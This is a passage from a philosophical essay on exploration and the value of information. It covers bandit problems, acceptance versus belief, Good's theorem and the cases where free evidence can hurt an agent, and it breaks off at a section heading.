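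Watching too much is easier to defend. Navarro and Newell (2014), in *Information versus reward in a changing world*, gave 108 people a watch-or-bet task and told half of them that the more frequent light might change. In one illustrative game, a computer model that assumed nothing ever changed scored 29 points if that was true and −11 if it was false. A model that allowed for a 5% chance of change on every trial scored 21 and 15 in the same two cases. A bettor who is unsure whether the more frequent light will change has good reason to keep checking. Someone who checks gives up the chance to bet on that trial, but never has to bet on the light that seems less likely.

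### Learning about one project while profiting from another

Avner, Mannor and Shamir (2012), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version of the bandit problem in which the agent picks two options each round, one whose payoff it receives but doesn't see, and another whose payoff it sees but doesn't receive. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Decoupled Bandits* (2025) gives two practical examples. A radio can listen on one channel while transmitting on another, and an engineer can test risky movements in a simulator while the real robot does what already works.

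Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, worked out the best plan for an agent that discounts later payoffs. The agent faces two projects. A good project yields a steady reward, and a bad one yields nothing. At every moment the agent chooses one project to profit from and separately decides how to divide its attention between the two. Attending to a project sometimes reveals whether it is good. Profiting from it teaches the agent nothing, just as someone saving for retirement may learn little about a company from owning its shares.

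With full separation, the agent always profits from the project it ranks highest for immediate return and explores only by directing its attention, so it never has to take an action that it expects to yield less.

Suppose the agent in the running example can take the familiar option and look at the new one in the same round. At a credence of 0.05, it gets 0.5 now and takes whichever option is better from the next round on. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5), or 5.225. Without separation, the agent's best plan was to take the familiar option forever, which is worth 5.

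| Credence in the new option | Best plan if the agent must try it to learn | Best plan if it can look without trying | Gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.225 | 0.225 |
| 1/11 | 5 | 5.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 6.15 | 6.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0 |

The gain is greatest at 1/11, where the agent is indifferent between trying the option and avoiding it. Lizzeri and colleagues likewise find that separation helps most at intermediate credences and with intermediate patience. A very patient agent loses little by trying things out, and a very impatient one gains little from what it would learn.

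They also studied partial separation, in which at least a share α of the agent's attention has to go to the project it is profiting from. Suppose one project pays a sure amount *s*, and the other pays *h* if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Let *r* be the agent's discount rate and λ the rate at which full attention brings news. The agent should take the uncertain project whenever its credence that the project is good exceeds

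(*r* + λ(1 − α)) × *s* / ((*r* + λ) × *h* − λ × α × *s*).

With payoffs of 0.5 and 1 and a news rate nine times the discount rate, this cutoff is 1/11 when α is 1, as in the running example. It rises to about 0.16 when α is 0.9, 0.35 when α is 0.5, and 0.5 when α is 0. The immediate ranking also changes at 0.5, so an agent with full separation never chooses the project that pays less now. An agent has reason to choose that project only to the extent that choosing it is the way to learn about it.

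What the agent should study depends on whether news could change what it does. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 that project A is good and would pay 10, and a credence of 0.3 that project B is good and would pay 20. A bad project pays nothing, so the expected payoff is 8 for A and 6 for B. Learning the truth about A would add 1.2 to the agent's expected payoff, because there is a 0.2 chance that A is bad and the agent would then switch to B. Learning the truth about B would add 0.3 × (20 − 8), or 3.6. If news about both arrives at the same rate, the agent should work on A and study B. But if B would pay only 7 when good, the agent would stay with A even after learning that B is good, so it should study A.

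As a result, no Gittins index can tell the agent what to study. Consider three projects:

| Project | Credence that it is good | Payoff if good | Expected payoff | Rate of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7 | 4.9 | 3 |

If the choice is between projects 1 and 2, the agent should study 1. If it is between 2 and 3, the agent should study 2, because even a good project 3 would yield less than the agent already expects from 2. But if it is between 3 and 1, the agent should study 3, because information about 3 arrives quickly. If each project had its own index, project 1 would need a higher index than 2, 2 a higher one than 3, and 3 a higher one than 1, which is impossible.

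Separation also prevents incomplete learning. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that an agent that can direct even a little attention away from the project it is using will eventually profit from the best project. In the ordinary bandit problem, the agent may settle permanently on the worse one. The proof requires an agent that lives indefinitely. If a series of short-lived agents each inherited the problem, perhaps none would have time to benefit from a slow investigation.

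When only good news can arrive and the two projects look the same at first, the best plan is to profit from one and study the other until news comes. The longer no news comes, the more confident the agent becomes that the project it is studying is the worse one. It keeps studying that project because only good news about it could change what the agent does. In this case, the agent can investigate an option it believes is inferior without inconsistency.

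### Attitudes for acting on what one does not believe

Somebody has to take a new drug before anyone can learn whether it works, so medicine as a whole can't separate learning from treatment in this way. Several philosophers have instead proposed separating two attitudes within the agent, one that responds to evidence and one that guides action.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen describes believing a claim as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. A lawyer who feels sure that a client is guilty can still accept that the client is innocent and build the defense on that premise. Cohen argues that people can decide what to accept, although they can't believe things at will. A doctor with a credence of 0.3 that a new drug works could therefore plan treatment on the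 premise that it does.

Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), adds that people accept different things for different purposes. He imagines planning a large building project when each contractor can give only a range of possible costs. To decide whether he can afford it, he assumes that every cost will be at the top of its range, but he would not assume this if someone offered him a bet on the actual total. An agent that explores optimistically does the same with a favorable estimate, using it as a premise when choosing an option but not when pricing a bet.

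Bas van Fraassen's notion of acceptance, from *The Scientific Image* (1980), is less useful to an explorer. A scientist who accepts a theory in his sense uses it to explain things and plan research, without having to believe what it implies about unobservable things such as electrons. But the scientist must believe that the theory is right about everything observable. The new option's payoff is observable, so an agent with a credence of 0.05 that the option will pay 1 can't accept that claim in van Fraassen's sense.

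Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theory that has solved the greatest number of important problems so far, but they may reasonably pursue a rival that has solved fewer if it has recently been solving them faster. Pursuit requires neither belief nor acceptance. Of these proposals, Laudan's is the closest to reasoning about the value of information, since a theory's recent rate of progress is a rough guide to what more work on it might bring.

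The most recent proposal is endorsement, which Fleisher describes in *How to Endorse Conciliationism* (2020) as committed advocacy of a claim in research, distinct from both full belief and degrees of belief. He argues in *Rational Endorsement* (2018) that a researcher may endorse a theory partly because doing so will help inquiry as a whole, for example by spreading researchers over more theories, though this would be a poor reason to believe it.

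In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that endorsing a theory without believing it isn't deceptive and so can be perfectly sincere. This depends on whether the audience understands that researchers often argue for theories they don't believe. A patient who hears a doctor recommend a drug, for example, will normally assume that the doctor believes in it. Fleisher also suggests that endorsement can survive discouraging evidence better than belief can.

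### What these attitudes add to the value of information

At a credence of 0.3, the agent in the running example doesn't need any of these attitudes, because its plan to try the new option and return to the familiar one if the try fails already has the highest expected total. Planning to return makes sense only because the agent takes seriously that the new option may be bad. An agent that used "the new option is good" as a premise in all its reasoning would not plan to go back.

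Acceptance therefore has to be limited to certain purposes, and the agent needs its credences to decide which ones. If its credence that the option is good is 0.05, accepting that the option is good would lead the agent to try it, at an expected loss of 0.225. Cohen and Bratman explain how an agent can act on a premise it doesn't believe, but they don't give the agent a reason to do so in this case.

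*Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* reports the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that science does not require commitment to any theory. Jeffrey held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to use those probabilities. Such a scientist would still have to choose experiments, but could do so by combining the probabilities with the value of what each experiment might show.

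The best reply to Jeffrey is that real researchers can't do the calculation. A project may involve hundreds of decisions over several years, and nobody can recalculate the value of every possible plan at each one. It is much easier to suppose that a theory is true, work out what should follow, and test that. Accepting the theory for a set period can also carry a researcher through tests that seem worthless individually. The weak tests described earlier were useful only in pairs, so an agent that looked only one step ahead never began them. It would have begun if it had agreed to act as if the option were good until it had done both. A planner with unlimited computing power would do both tests anyway, so acceptance saves the agent calculation but gives it no new reason to test.

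Fleisher's reasons about the health of inquiry go further, because they concern benefits to people other than the researcher. But a researcher who cares about those benefits can count them in the value of working on a theory, so a theory with a credence of 0.1 may be the best one to work on. Endorsement adds an account of how the researcher may talk about the theory, and argue for it, without claiming to believe it.

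Talk is easier than action to separate from belief. In *Rationalism and social rationalism*, the blogger philosophybear (2023) recommends "double booking", or keeping one set of beliefs for advocacy and another for action. For example, a doctor who favors an unusual cancer treatment should argue for it based on their own judgment, but give much more weight to the majority of experts when treating a patient.

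If every doctor followed this advice without exception, they would debate the treatment but never try it. Philosophybear recognizes this difficulty and makes an exception for actions that are an important part of exploring competing ideas, such as a scientist's choice of experiments. The exception covers exactly the cases that made exploration puzzling. When the action is the test, the two sets of beliefs support different actions, and the agent still has to weigh the downsides of the test against what it might show.

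Sometimes belief has effects that no other attitude can prevent. Carr (2025), in *Interventions in inquiry*, imagines a researcher who gets decisive evidence that a close colleague has been cruel behind the researcher's back. If the researcher believes it, they won't be able to concentrate and will want to leave the job, but if they reject it, they will have a successful career and learn a great deal. Carr finds it implausible that rationality requires rejecting the evidence for the sake of this later learning. The researcher could keep the belief but accept, for work purposes, that the colleague is trustworthy, though this might not help, because the belief would still hurt. The agent in the running example doesn't have this problem, because its low credence doesn't stop it from trying the option or from seeing the result clearly.

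### Belief as readiness to act

All these proposals assume that an agent can believe one thing while acting on another. An older tradition denies this. In *The Emotions and the Will* (1859), the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain held that believing something means being prepared to act on it. On this view, someone who says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, with every reason to cross, doesn't believe it is safe.

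Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, defends a modern version. He argues that someone who sincerely agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid doesn't fully believe it unless they also live accordingly. He favors this use of the word "belief" because it directs attention to what matters most. His argument gives more reason to deny full belief to a person who professes a view and never acts on it than to an explorer who makes one surprising choice.

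Frank Ramsey turned Bain's idea into a way of measuring degrees of belief. In *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926, he imagines a traveler who comes to a crossroads and takes the road that seems more likely to be right. The traveler then sees someone across the fields who could be asked the way. How far the traveler would walk to ask shows how confident he is. If the right road is worth *R* to him, the wrong one *W*, and the longest detour he would make costs *c*, then his credence that he is on the right road is

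1 − *c* / (*R* − *W*).

Suppose the wrong road would delay the traveler by an hour and he would take a detour of at most 15 minutes to check. His credence that he is on the right road is then 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. Ramsey uses the value of information to measure belief. The traveler goes out of his way to check a road he already thinks is right, and the longest detour he would accept shows how much doubt he has.

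An observer can also infer the credence of the patient agent that turns down a sure 0.8 per round to try the new option. If the observer knows that the agent's discount factor is 0.9 and finds that it would switch to the sure option if it paid 0.81, solving the Gittins formula for the credence gives 0.3. So people who define belief by action can infer credences from whole plans instead of single choices, and don't have to say that every explorer has inflated beliefs.

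Leonard Savage developed this approach furthest, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed seven conditions on a person's preferences among possible acts. One is that someone who would prefer A to B if they knew it would rain, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer A to B without knowing whether it will rain. Savage proved that anyone who meets all seven always prefers the act with the higher expected value, calculated from a scale of values and a unique set of credences.

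We could find the agent's credence that the new option is good by offering it a choice between a prize if the option is good and the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If the agent is indifferent when 30 of the balls are red, its credence is 0.3. This method assumes that the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the option is good. If the agent would enjoy the prize twice as much in one case, we would infer the wrong credence from its choices.

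### Redescribing explorers as planners

If beliefs are whatever best explains an agent's choices, an agent that seems to choose against its own ranking of whole plans may have different credences from the ones we attributed to it. A theorem the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s gives this suggestion considerable support.

A plan is admissible if no other plan does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Wald's complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every admissible plan has the highest expected payoff for some set of starting credences. Therefore, someone who follows an admissible rule without thinking about probabilities chooses as a planner with those credences might.

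With two hypotheses, that the new option is good or that it is bad, each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with its total under one hypothesis on each axis. The agent can choose at random between any two plans, so it can also reach every point on the straight line between them, and the reachable points form a convex region. An admissible plan lies on the outer edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the credences for which the plan is best.

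In the running example, never trying the new option gives the point (5, 5), and trying it at once gives (10, 4.5). The edge is the line between them. Moving from the first point to the second gains 5 if the option is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad. The expected gain equals the expected loss when 5*p* = 0.5(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/11.

A Thompson sampler with a credence of 0.05 gets 6.72 if the option is good and 4.83 if it is bad, which is a point on this line. An observer could therefore describe it as a planner with a credence of 1/11 that is indifferent to when it tries the option. The same description fits any agent that tries the option after a random delay and then keeps whichever option is better, including a sampler with a credence of 0.8, which usually tries the option early but sometimes waits. The description therefore gives both samplers a credence of 1/11, even though their stored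 credences are 0.05 and 0.8 and they would bet on the new option at very different odds.

With finitely many hypotheses, Wald's theorem holds if the agent can randomize, payoffs are bounded, and the set of achievable results includes its boundary. With infinitely many hypotheses, some admissible plans may not be best under any ordinary set of credences. They may only be limits of sequences of plans that are each best under some ordinary credences, or be best under "credences" that don't add up to 1.

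Many exploring rules aren't admissible. An agent that has found the new option bad and still takes it in 5% of rounds does worse than one that stops, and no credences would make its plan best. Thompson sampling is also inadmissible for the six-digit lock if an agent that passes can test a combination for free. Passing and testing the combinations in random order does better than guessing them, whatever the right combination is, so the sampler can't be redescribed as a planner that maximizes the same payoff.

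Even when a redescription is available, it may not give the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent will pay no more than 0.05 for a ticket that pays 1 if the new option is good, but tries the option straight away. A planner that cared only about the payoffs would try it only with a credence of at least 1/11 (about 0.09) that it is good, but the ticket price implies a credence of 0.05, so no single credence fits both choices.

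Someone who defines belief by action could call this agent inconsistent, but it may instead value knowing the answer for its own sake. If finding out is worth at least 0.225 to the agent, apart from any later reward, then trying the option is a best choice at a credence of 0.05. Either a higher credence or curiosity could explain why the agent tries the option, and we can distinguish these explanations only by its other choices, such as the price it puts on the ticket.

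### An agent with credences and no preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to defining credences by preferences at all. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), they describe a Zen monk who looks out over a valley and is confident that one mountain stands on the far side and another doesn't. He is also indifferent among all things, including winning and losing a bet, so he wouldn't accept one at any odds. If such a monk is possible, having a credence can't be the same as having certain preferences.

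Someone who defines belief by action could answer that the monk's credences consist in what he would choose if he began to care. But whatever made him care might also change his confidence, and his choices would then reflect his new credences rather than his present ones. It would also be strange if his present confidence about the mountains depended on what he would do as a very different person. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic concept that people understand through its many connections with evidence, feeling and choice, but can't define by any one of these.

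The argument depends on whether the monk is possible. A critic may doubt that anything could make his credence 0.9 rather than 0.6 if he never wants anything. Even so, the example shows that someone's preferences can be evidence about their credences without settling what credences are, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature without settling what temperature is.

The example of the monk does not justify exploring at a credence of 0.05. He ranks no plan above another, so he has no reason to try the new option or to avoid it. Ramsey and Savage are still right that when agents do have preferences, their credences and values together affect how they bet, how far they will go to check, and which plans they follow. If a doctor claims a credence of 0.3 in a drug but neither prescribes it nor thinks a trial worthwhile under any circumstances, others have good reason to doubt that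 number.

One exploratory choice is much weaker evidence of belief, since it may come from patience rather than confidence. An agent with a credence of 0.05 may try the option because it is curious or because it is following a rule its designer imposed. If it would still pay only 0.05 for the ticket, there is little reason to think its belief changed before it tried the option.

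## Whether information is always worth having

The argument that beliefs alone can motivate exploring depends on information never having a negative value. If an agent could expect to do worse by learning something, its ranking of whole plans might put even a free trial below no trial at all. Good's theorem rules this out only under certain conditions:

- Learning costs nothing and doesn't change how much any outcome is worth.
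- The agent will update its credences correctly and act on them.
- It maximizes expected payoff.
- It has a single credence in each possibility.
- What it learns will be true, and it will be able to tell exactly what it has learned.
- The facts, and other people's behavior, don't depend on whether it learns or what it chooses.
- It will face the same decision, about the same thing, whether or not it looks.

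Failures of the first condition are easy to handle, because the agent can subtract whatever it loses by getting the information. Some of these losses aren't obvious. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of the novel you are reading. Hearing the ending would spoil the book, so the information isn't free.

An agent that expects to misuse evidence also has a reason to avoid it. With one round of the running example left, the weak test that moves a credence of 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.2 is worth nothing. But if the agent knows it will overreact to a good result and take the new option, then testing gives it an expected 0.4 half the time and 0.5 the other half, or 0.45 on average, so it would do better to skip the test and take the sure 0.5.

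### Agents that weight risk

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a lottery with 100 tickets. You hold one ticket, without knowing its number, and choose between two options. The safe option pays $1,000 whatever your number is. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. The gamble's expected payoff is $1,090, but many people prefer the safe option.

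The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this preference can be rational even for someone who values every dollar equally. The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the gamble is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = $990.10,

which is less than $1,000.

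Now suppose you can find out for free whether your number is between 1 and 11. If it is, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and you will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Looking first therefore gives you the same payoff on every ticket as taking the gamble, which you currently value at $990.10, so you would pay up to $9.90 not to look.

Buchak explained such cases in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). Evidence can mislead, as it misled the person who went out on a windy day, and here it misleads you if you hold ticket 1. The possible gains always make up for this risk for an agent that maximizes expected payoff, but they may not for one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

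Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might still be irrational for someone who wanted only accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that refusing can be rational even for such a person, if weighting risk is rational. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.65 in some claim, and free evidence is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.6. The evidence may move the credence away from the truth. On a measure of accuracy suited to an agent that squares probabilities, where a perfect score is 0, the risk-weighted score falls from −0.455 without the evidence to −0.470 with it. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether to accept this result or treat it as a reason to reject risk-weighting.

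### Agents without a single credence

Some philosophers think that scarce evidence can justify a range of credences instead of a single number. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that agents with such credences may pay to avoid free evidence.

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to pick an urn and then draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

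Before you know which urn it is, your credence in black is exactly 0.5, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. The bet's expected payoff is 1. Once you learn which urn the coin picked, your credence in black becomes the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected payoff could be anything from −1 to 3. If you follow gamma-maximin, which means always choosing the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, you will then refuse the bet, whichever urn it is, and get 0. Since you can foresee this, you would pay almost 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

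Bradley and Steele find this hard to accept, because a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. They prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless some other option is better according to every credence in the range. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows doing so. They say earlier work implies that no rule for imprecise credences can do better in this respect.

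### Evidence the agent may misidentify

Even an agent that has precise credences and maximizes expected payoff may have to refuse evidence if it can't tell what it has learned. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, imagines someone about to look at and smell a wall. Their credence is 0.99 that the wall is red and made of sandalwood, 0.005 that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and 0.005 that it is red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it.

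Das assumes that seeing a red wall provides evidence that it is red, not just that it looks red. A trick light would prevent the person from getting this evidence, but they wouldn't notice. Their credence that the wall is red sandalwood rises whether or not one of their senses is fooled. If nothing is wrong, their senses rule out both alternatives, and the credence rises to 1. If one sense is fooled, the other still rules out one alternative, and the credence rises to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995.

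Suppose they must choose between a sure 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before examining the wall, they prefer the sure payoff, since they expect 0.99 from the bet. After looking and smelling, they will always take the bet. By their present credences, then, examining the wall lowers their expected payoff by 0.0025. Das proves that whenever an agent's way of updating is certain to raise its credence in some claim, there is some decision it should make before looking.

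One reply is that the evidence is only that the wall looks red and smells of sandalwood. This evidence would be the same in all three cases, so the credence would stay at 0.99 and looking would do no harm. Das answers that if evidence is only ever about appearances, an infant seeing a hand for the first time can be confident that it is there only if the infant already has, without evidence, a low credence that appearances deceive. People can also be wrong about appearances. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may, for a few seconds, mistake an ice-cold sensation for a hot one.

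Pettigrew collects several results that extend Good's theorem to evidence that doesn't meet its conditions. He illustrates the difficulty with such evidence using a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre. Your credence in each color is 1/3. If you ask, the owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those colors, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre, so the answer will be true. If you just rule out the color the owner leaves out, your credence in teal will be 1/2 after either answer. You will then accept a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, even though you expect to lose 1/3 on it by the credences you had before asking.

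The handkerchief case violates a general condition called Total Trust. Under this condition, if you suppose that your later self will expect at least a certain amount from an uncertain quantity, such as the payoff of a gamble, then on that supposition you should expect at least that amount now. Here, you know your later self will expect to gain 1/2 from the gamble, but you now expect to lose 1/3. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that Total Trust holds if and only if free evidence never has a negative expected value, whatever the decision.

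Miriam Schoenfield showed that you can avoid the loss by updating on the fact that you received the evidence, not just on what it states. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so after that answer you would decline the gamble. After "rose or teal", you would accept it and expect to gain 1/2. Asking is then worth 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. With this method, free evidence never has a negative expected value, even if it is sometimes false.

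The remedy is convincing for the handkerchief, because you can hear which answer the owner gives. It is less clear that it would help with Das's wall, where the person can't tell whether their eyes have given them evidence. Pettigrew thinks agents can face situations like this, and should then refuse to look if the evidence will mislead them in the coming decision. Uncertainty about evidence isn't enough to cause the problem, since *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends Good's result to a method of updating on uncertain evidence.

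### When others react to the learning

Information can also hurt an agent because others know the agent has it. Suppose you own a sealed box that contains either $100 or nothing, with equal chance. A collector who enjoys opening boxes offers you $52 for it. If the collector sees you look inside, they will withdraw the offer, because they know you would sell only an empty box. You would then keep a box worth $50 on average, which is less than the offer, so you should refuse to look even if looking is free. If you could look in secret, you would keep a full box and sell an empty one, for an average of $76. The information itself is therefore worth $24 to you, but you lose $26 if the collector sees you get it.

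A similar problem can arise when someone predicts your choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if they expect you to take only that box, and nothing if they expect you also to take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcome you should expect on learning that you have chosen them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that follows this theory takes only the closed box and expects $990,000. If the agent could see inside first, it would take both boxes whatever it saw. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so the agent would expect only $11,000 and would therefore refuse to look.

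Neither case contradicts Good's argument, which assumes that gathering information doesn't affect the outcomes. Anyone deciding whether to run an experiment in public has to weigh what they would learn against how other people would react.

### When the thing to be predicted changes

Observing for longer can also lead to a worse choice. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study someone who watches a changing system and must guess its state on a final day. Their examples include a navy tracking a submarine and a hospital screening a patient before a procedure.

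In one of their examples, the system has two states and starts in state A with probability 2/3. From A it stays in A the next day with probability 2/3, and from B it moves to A with probability 1/2. A correct guess earns 1. If the final day is day one, the best guess is A, which is worth 2/3, or about 0.667. If it is day two, the observer sees the state on day one before guessing, but the guess is worth only

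2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.611.

With two days of observation before a guess on day three, the value is 0.602, and it continues to fall toward 0.6.

The value falls because the observer must now guess where the system will be on day two, which is harder to predict than where it is on day one. In this example the observations neither raise nor lower the value, because A is always at least as good a guess as B, whatever the observer has seen. Someone who guessed A on day two without having looked would also expect 0.611. Good's theorem compares looking with not looking before the same choice. Shaiderman and Solan prove similarly that if the final day is fixed, starting to observe earlier never lowers the value.

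They also show that postponing the final day does no harm if the system starts in its long-run pattern, where the probability of each state stays the same from day to day. The later day is then no harder to predict in advance, and extra observations can only help. But the benefit soon runs out. If a submarine moves among four sectors and the navy searches one each day, after ten days further searching can raise the chance of a correct final guess by at most about 0.06.

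An agent who explores has to distinguish learning more before a decision from delaying it. A doctor who watches a patient for another week has more evidence, but the illness may have changed in that time.

### Keeping to a plan

In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye gives a single reply to the cases of risk-weighting, imprecise credences and misidentified evidence. With more evidence, the agent has more plans to choose from, because it can make its action depend on what it learns. It can still plan to ignore the evidence. So if the agent is certain to follow the plan that looks best in advance, better evidence can't make it worse off by its present standards.

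Ye applies this to a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock has one hand, which points to one of four unmarked positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. A glance from a distance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, for example, the agent learns that the hand is at 4, 1 or 2. The agent may then bet on "odd" or "even", winning $0.40 if it is right and losing $0.60 if it is wrong. Before looking, it would refuse both bets. After looking, it has three positions left. The two wrong ones are both even if the hand is at an odd position and both odd if the hand is at an even one, so an agent that updates in the usual way makes the wrong bet and is certain to lose $0.60.

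An agent that could commit to a plan in advance would not lose. It could refuse both bets whatever it saw, for a payoff of $0, or bet against the majority of the remaining positions. Ye calculates that the second plan has an expected payoff of $0.20 even if the agent identifies its evidence correctly only 80% of the time. The glance is therefore useful to an agent that keeps to its plan.

The same reply works for the lottery and the urns. You could plan to take the safe $1,000 whatever you learn about your ticket, or to accept the bet on black however the coin lands. Looking would then do no harm, though it might not help. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that such a commitment preserves the value of evidence, but call this result somewhat trivial.

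Writers on the value of evidence disagree about whether a rational agent would keep to such a plan. Once you learn that your ticket is one of the first eleven, you value the gamble at $1,653 and the safe option at $1,000. Most think that you should then choose by the preferences you have at that point, and that you should foresee this when deciding whether to look. Others reply that it is inconsistent to make a plan for exactly this situation and then drop it when the situation arises. Ye doesn't take sides, and claims only that more evidence never hurts an agent that is certain to keep to its plan.

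### Who may refuse a free trial

In the running example, neither risk-weighting nor imprecise credences could justify refusing a free look at the new option. With one round left, an agent that looks first gets 1 if the option is good and 0.5 if it is bad. Choosing either option without looking does no better in either case, so the agent doesn't need to weigh one case against the other. Agents that weight risk or have imprecise credences can have reason to refuse evidence only if it would leave some relevant uncertainty.

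The ticket holder and the gamma-maximin bettor avoid evidence because they expect to use it in ways they now disapprove of. Their refusal counts against their theories of choice more than against exploring, because a theory that recommends a plan and also recommends abandoning it later has a problem with choices over time. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains against her critics that agents who weight risk are rational, and someone who agrees may accept an occasional refusal as a consequence. For the owner of the sealed box, however, refusing to look is the best choice, and any sensible theory should recommend it. The same is true for someone who can't read a clock properly and has no way to commit to a plan.

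These theories make a bigger difference when a trial can lower the agent's total payoff. Trying the new option brings a total of 10 or 4.5, while the familiar option brings 5. At a credence of 0.3, an agent that squares probabilities values the trial at 4.5 + 0.3² × 5.5, or 4.995, so it won't try. It needs a credence just above 0.30, whereas an agent that maximizes expected payoff needs only about 0.09. A gamma-maximin agent whose credences range from 0.05 to 0.5 also refuses, because the trial is worth only 4.775 at its lowest credence. Bradley and Steele's rule would allow that agent to try the option or to leave it.

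Beliefs alone therefore don't determine whether exploring is the best choice. Two agents can both have a credence of 0.3 and fully understand what the trial would teach them, yet one will try the new option while the other refuses, because they weigh a possible loss of 0.5 differently against a possible gain of 5.

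## Whether an agent that knows its choice has beliefs about the alternatives

Every comparison so far has assumed that the agent has some belief about what would happen if it tried the new option. This is less obvious when the agent knows that it won't try it. Suppose a greedy agent with a credence of 0.3 in the new option understands its own habits and is certain that it will take the familiar one. The standard formula for its credence that a try would pay 1 is

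P(gets 1 | tries the option) = P(tries the option and gets 1) / P(tries the option).

Both probabilities on the right are 0, and 0/0 has no value, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out.

The running example avoids this problem easily. The credence of 0.3 is about the option, not the agent's choice, and the agent knows that a good option pays 1 to anyone who takes it. It can therefore work out what trying the option would bring without dividing by the probability that it tries it. But this assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on why the agent takes the option. An agent that has to learn how its actions affect the world, or that thinks of itself as part of that world, can't always assume this. If nothing constrains its belief about an action it never takes, that belief can be badly wrong and can also be why it never takes the action.

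### Credences about one's own acts

Some philosophers avoid assigning the alternatives zero probability by denying that a deliberating agent should have any credence about what it will choose. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such credences play no part in decisions, which depend on what the agent expects each act to bring and how much it likes the result.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and a friend offers a bet that pays $10 if the diner chooses red. The diner controls the result, so the bet is worth taking at any price up to $10. If a credence is the same thing as a fair betting price, the diner's credence in choosing red must be 1. White is then no longer a serious possibility for the diner, and Levi holds that an act the agent has ruled out isn't one of its options. Only the best option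 remains, so the agent has no use for a rule that picks the best one. Levi claims only that credences about one's own acts are useless in deliberation, not that they are contradictory.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek answers that betting prices are a poor measure of credence when the bet affects the result. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake. He also argues that rational agents needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, and that they may need time to work out which option is best. Even a diner who is certain of choosing red wine is able to choose white. And on Levi's view, a diner who gave red a 50% chance in the morning must have no credence about it while deliberating at dinner, though no new evidence explains the change.

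*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply by James Joyce, who agrees with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But an agent can avoid that mistake without giving up its credence about what it will do, by leaving an act's probability out of the calculation of its value.

Hájek and Joyce seem right about people, who are seldom certain what they will do. The dispute matters less for exploration, because both sides allow beliefs about acts the agent won't perform. Levi evaluates each option by the agent's credences in its consequences given that option, without assigning a credence to the option itself. Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional credences, so an agent can have credences conditional on an act with probability 0. Neither proposal settles what the agent should believe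 about an act it never performs.

### Taking five dollars over ten

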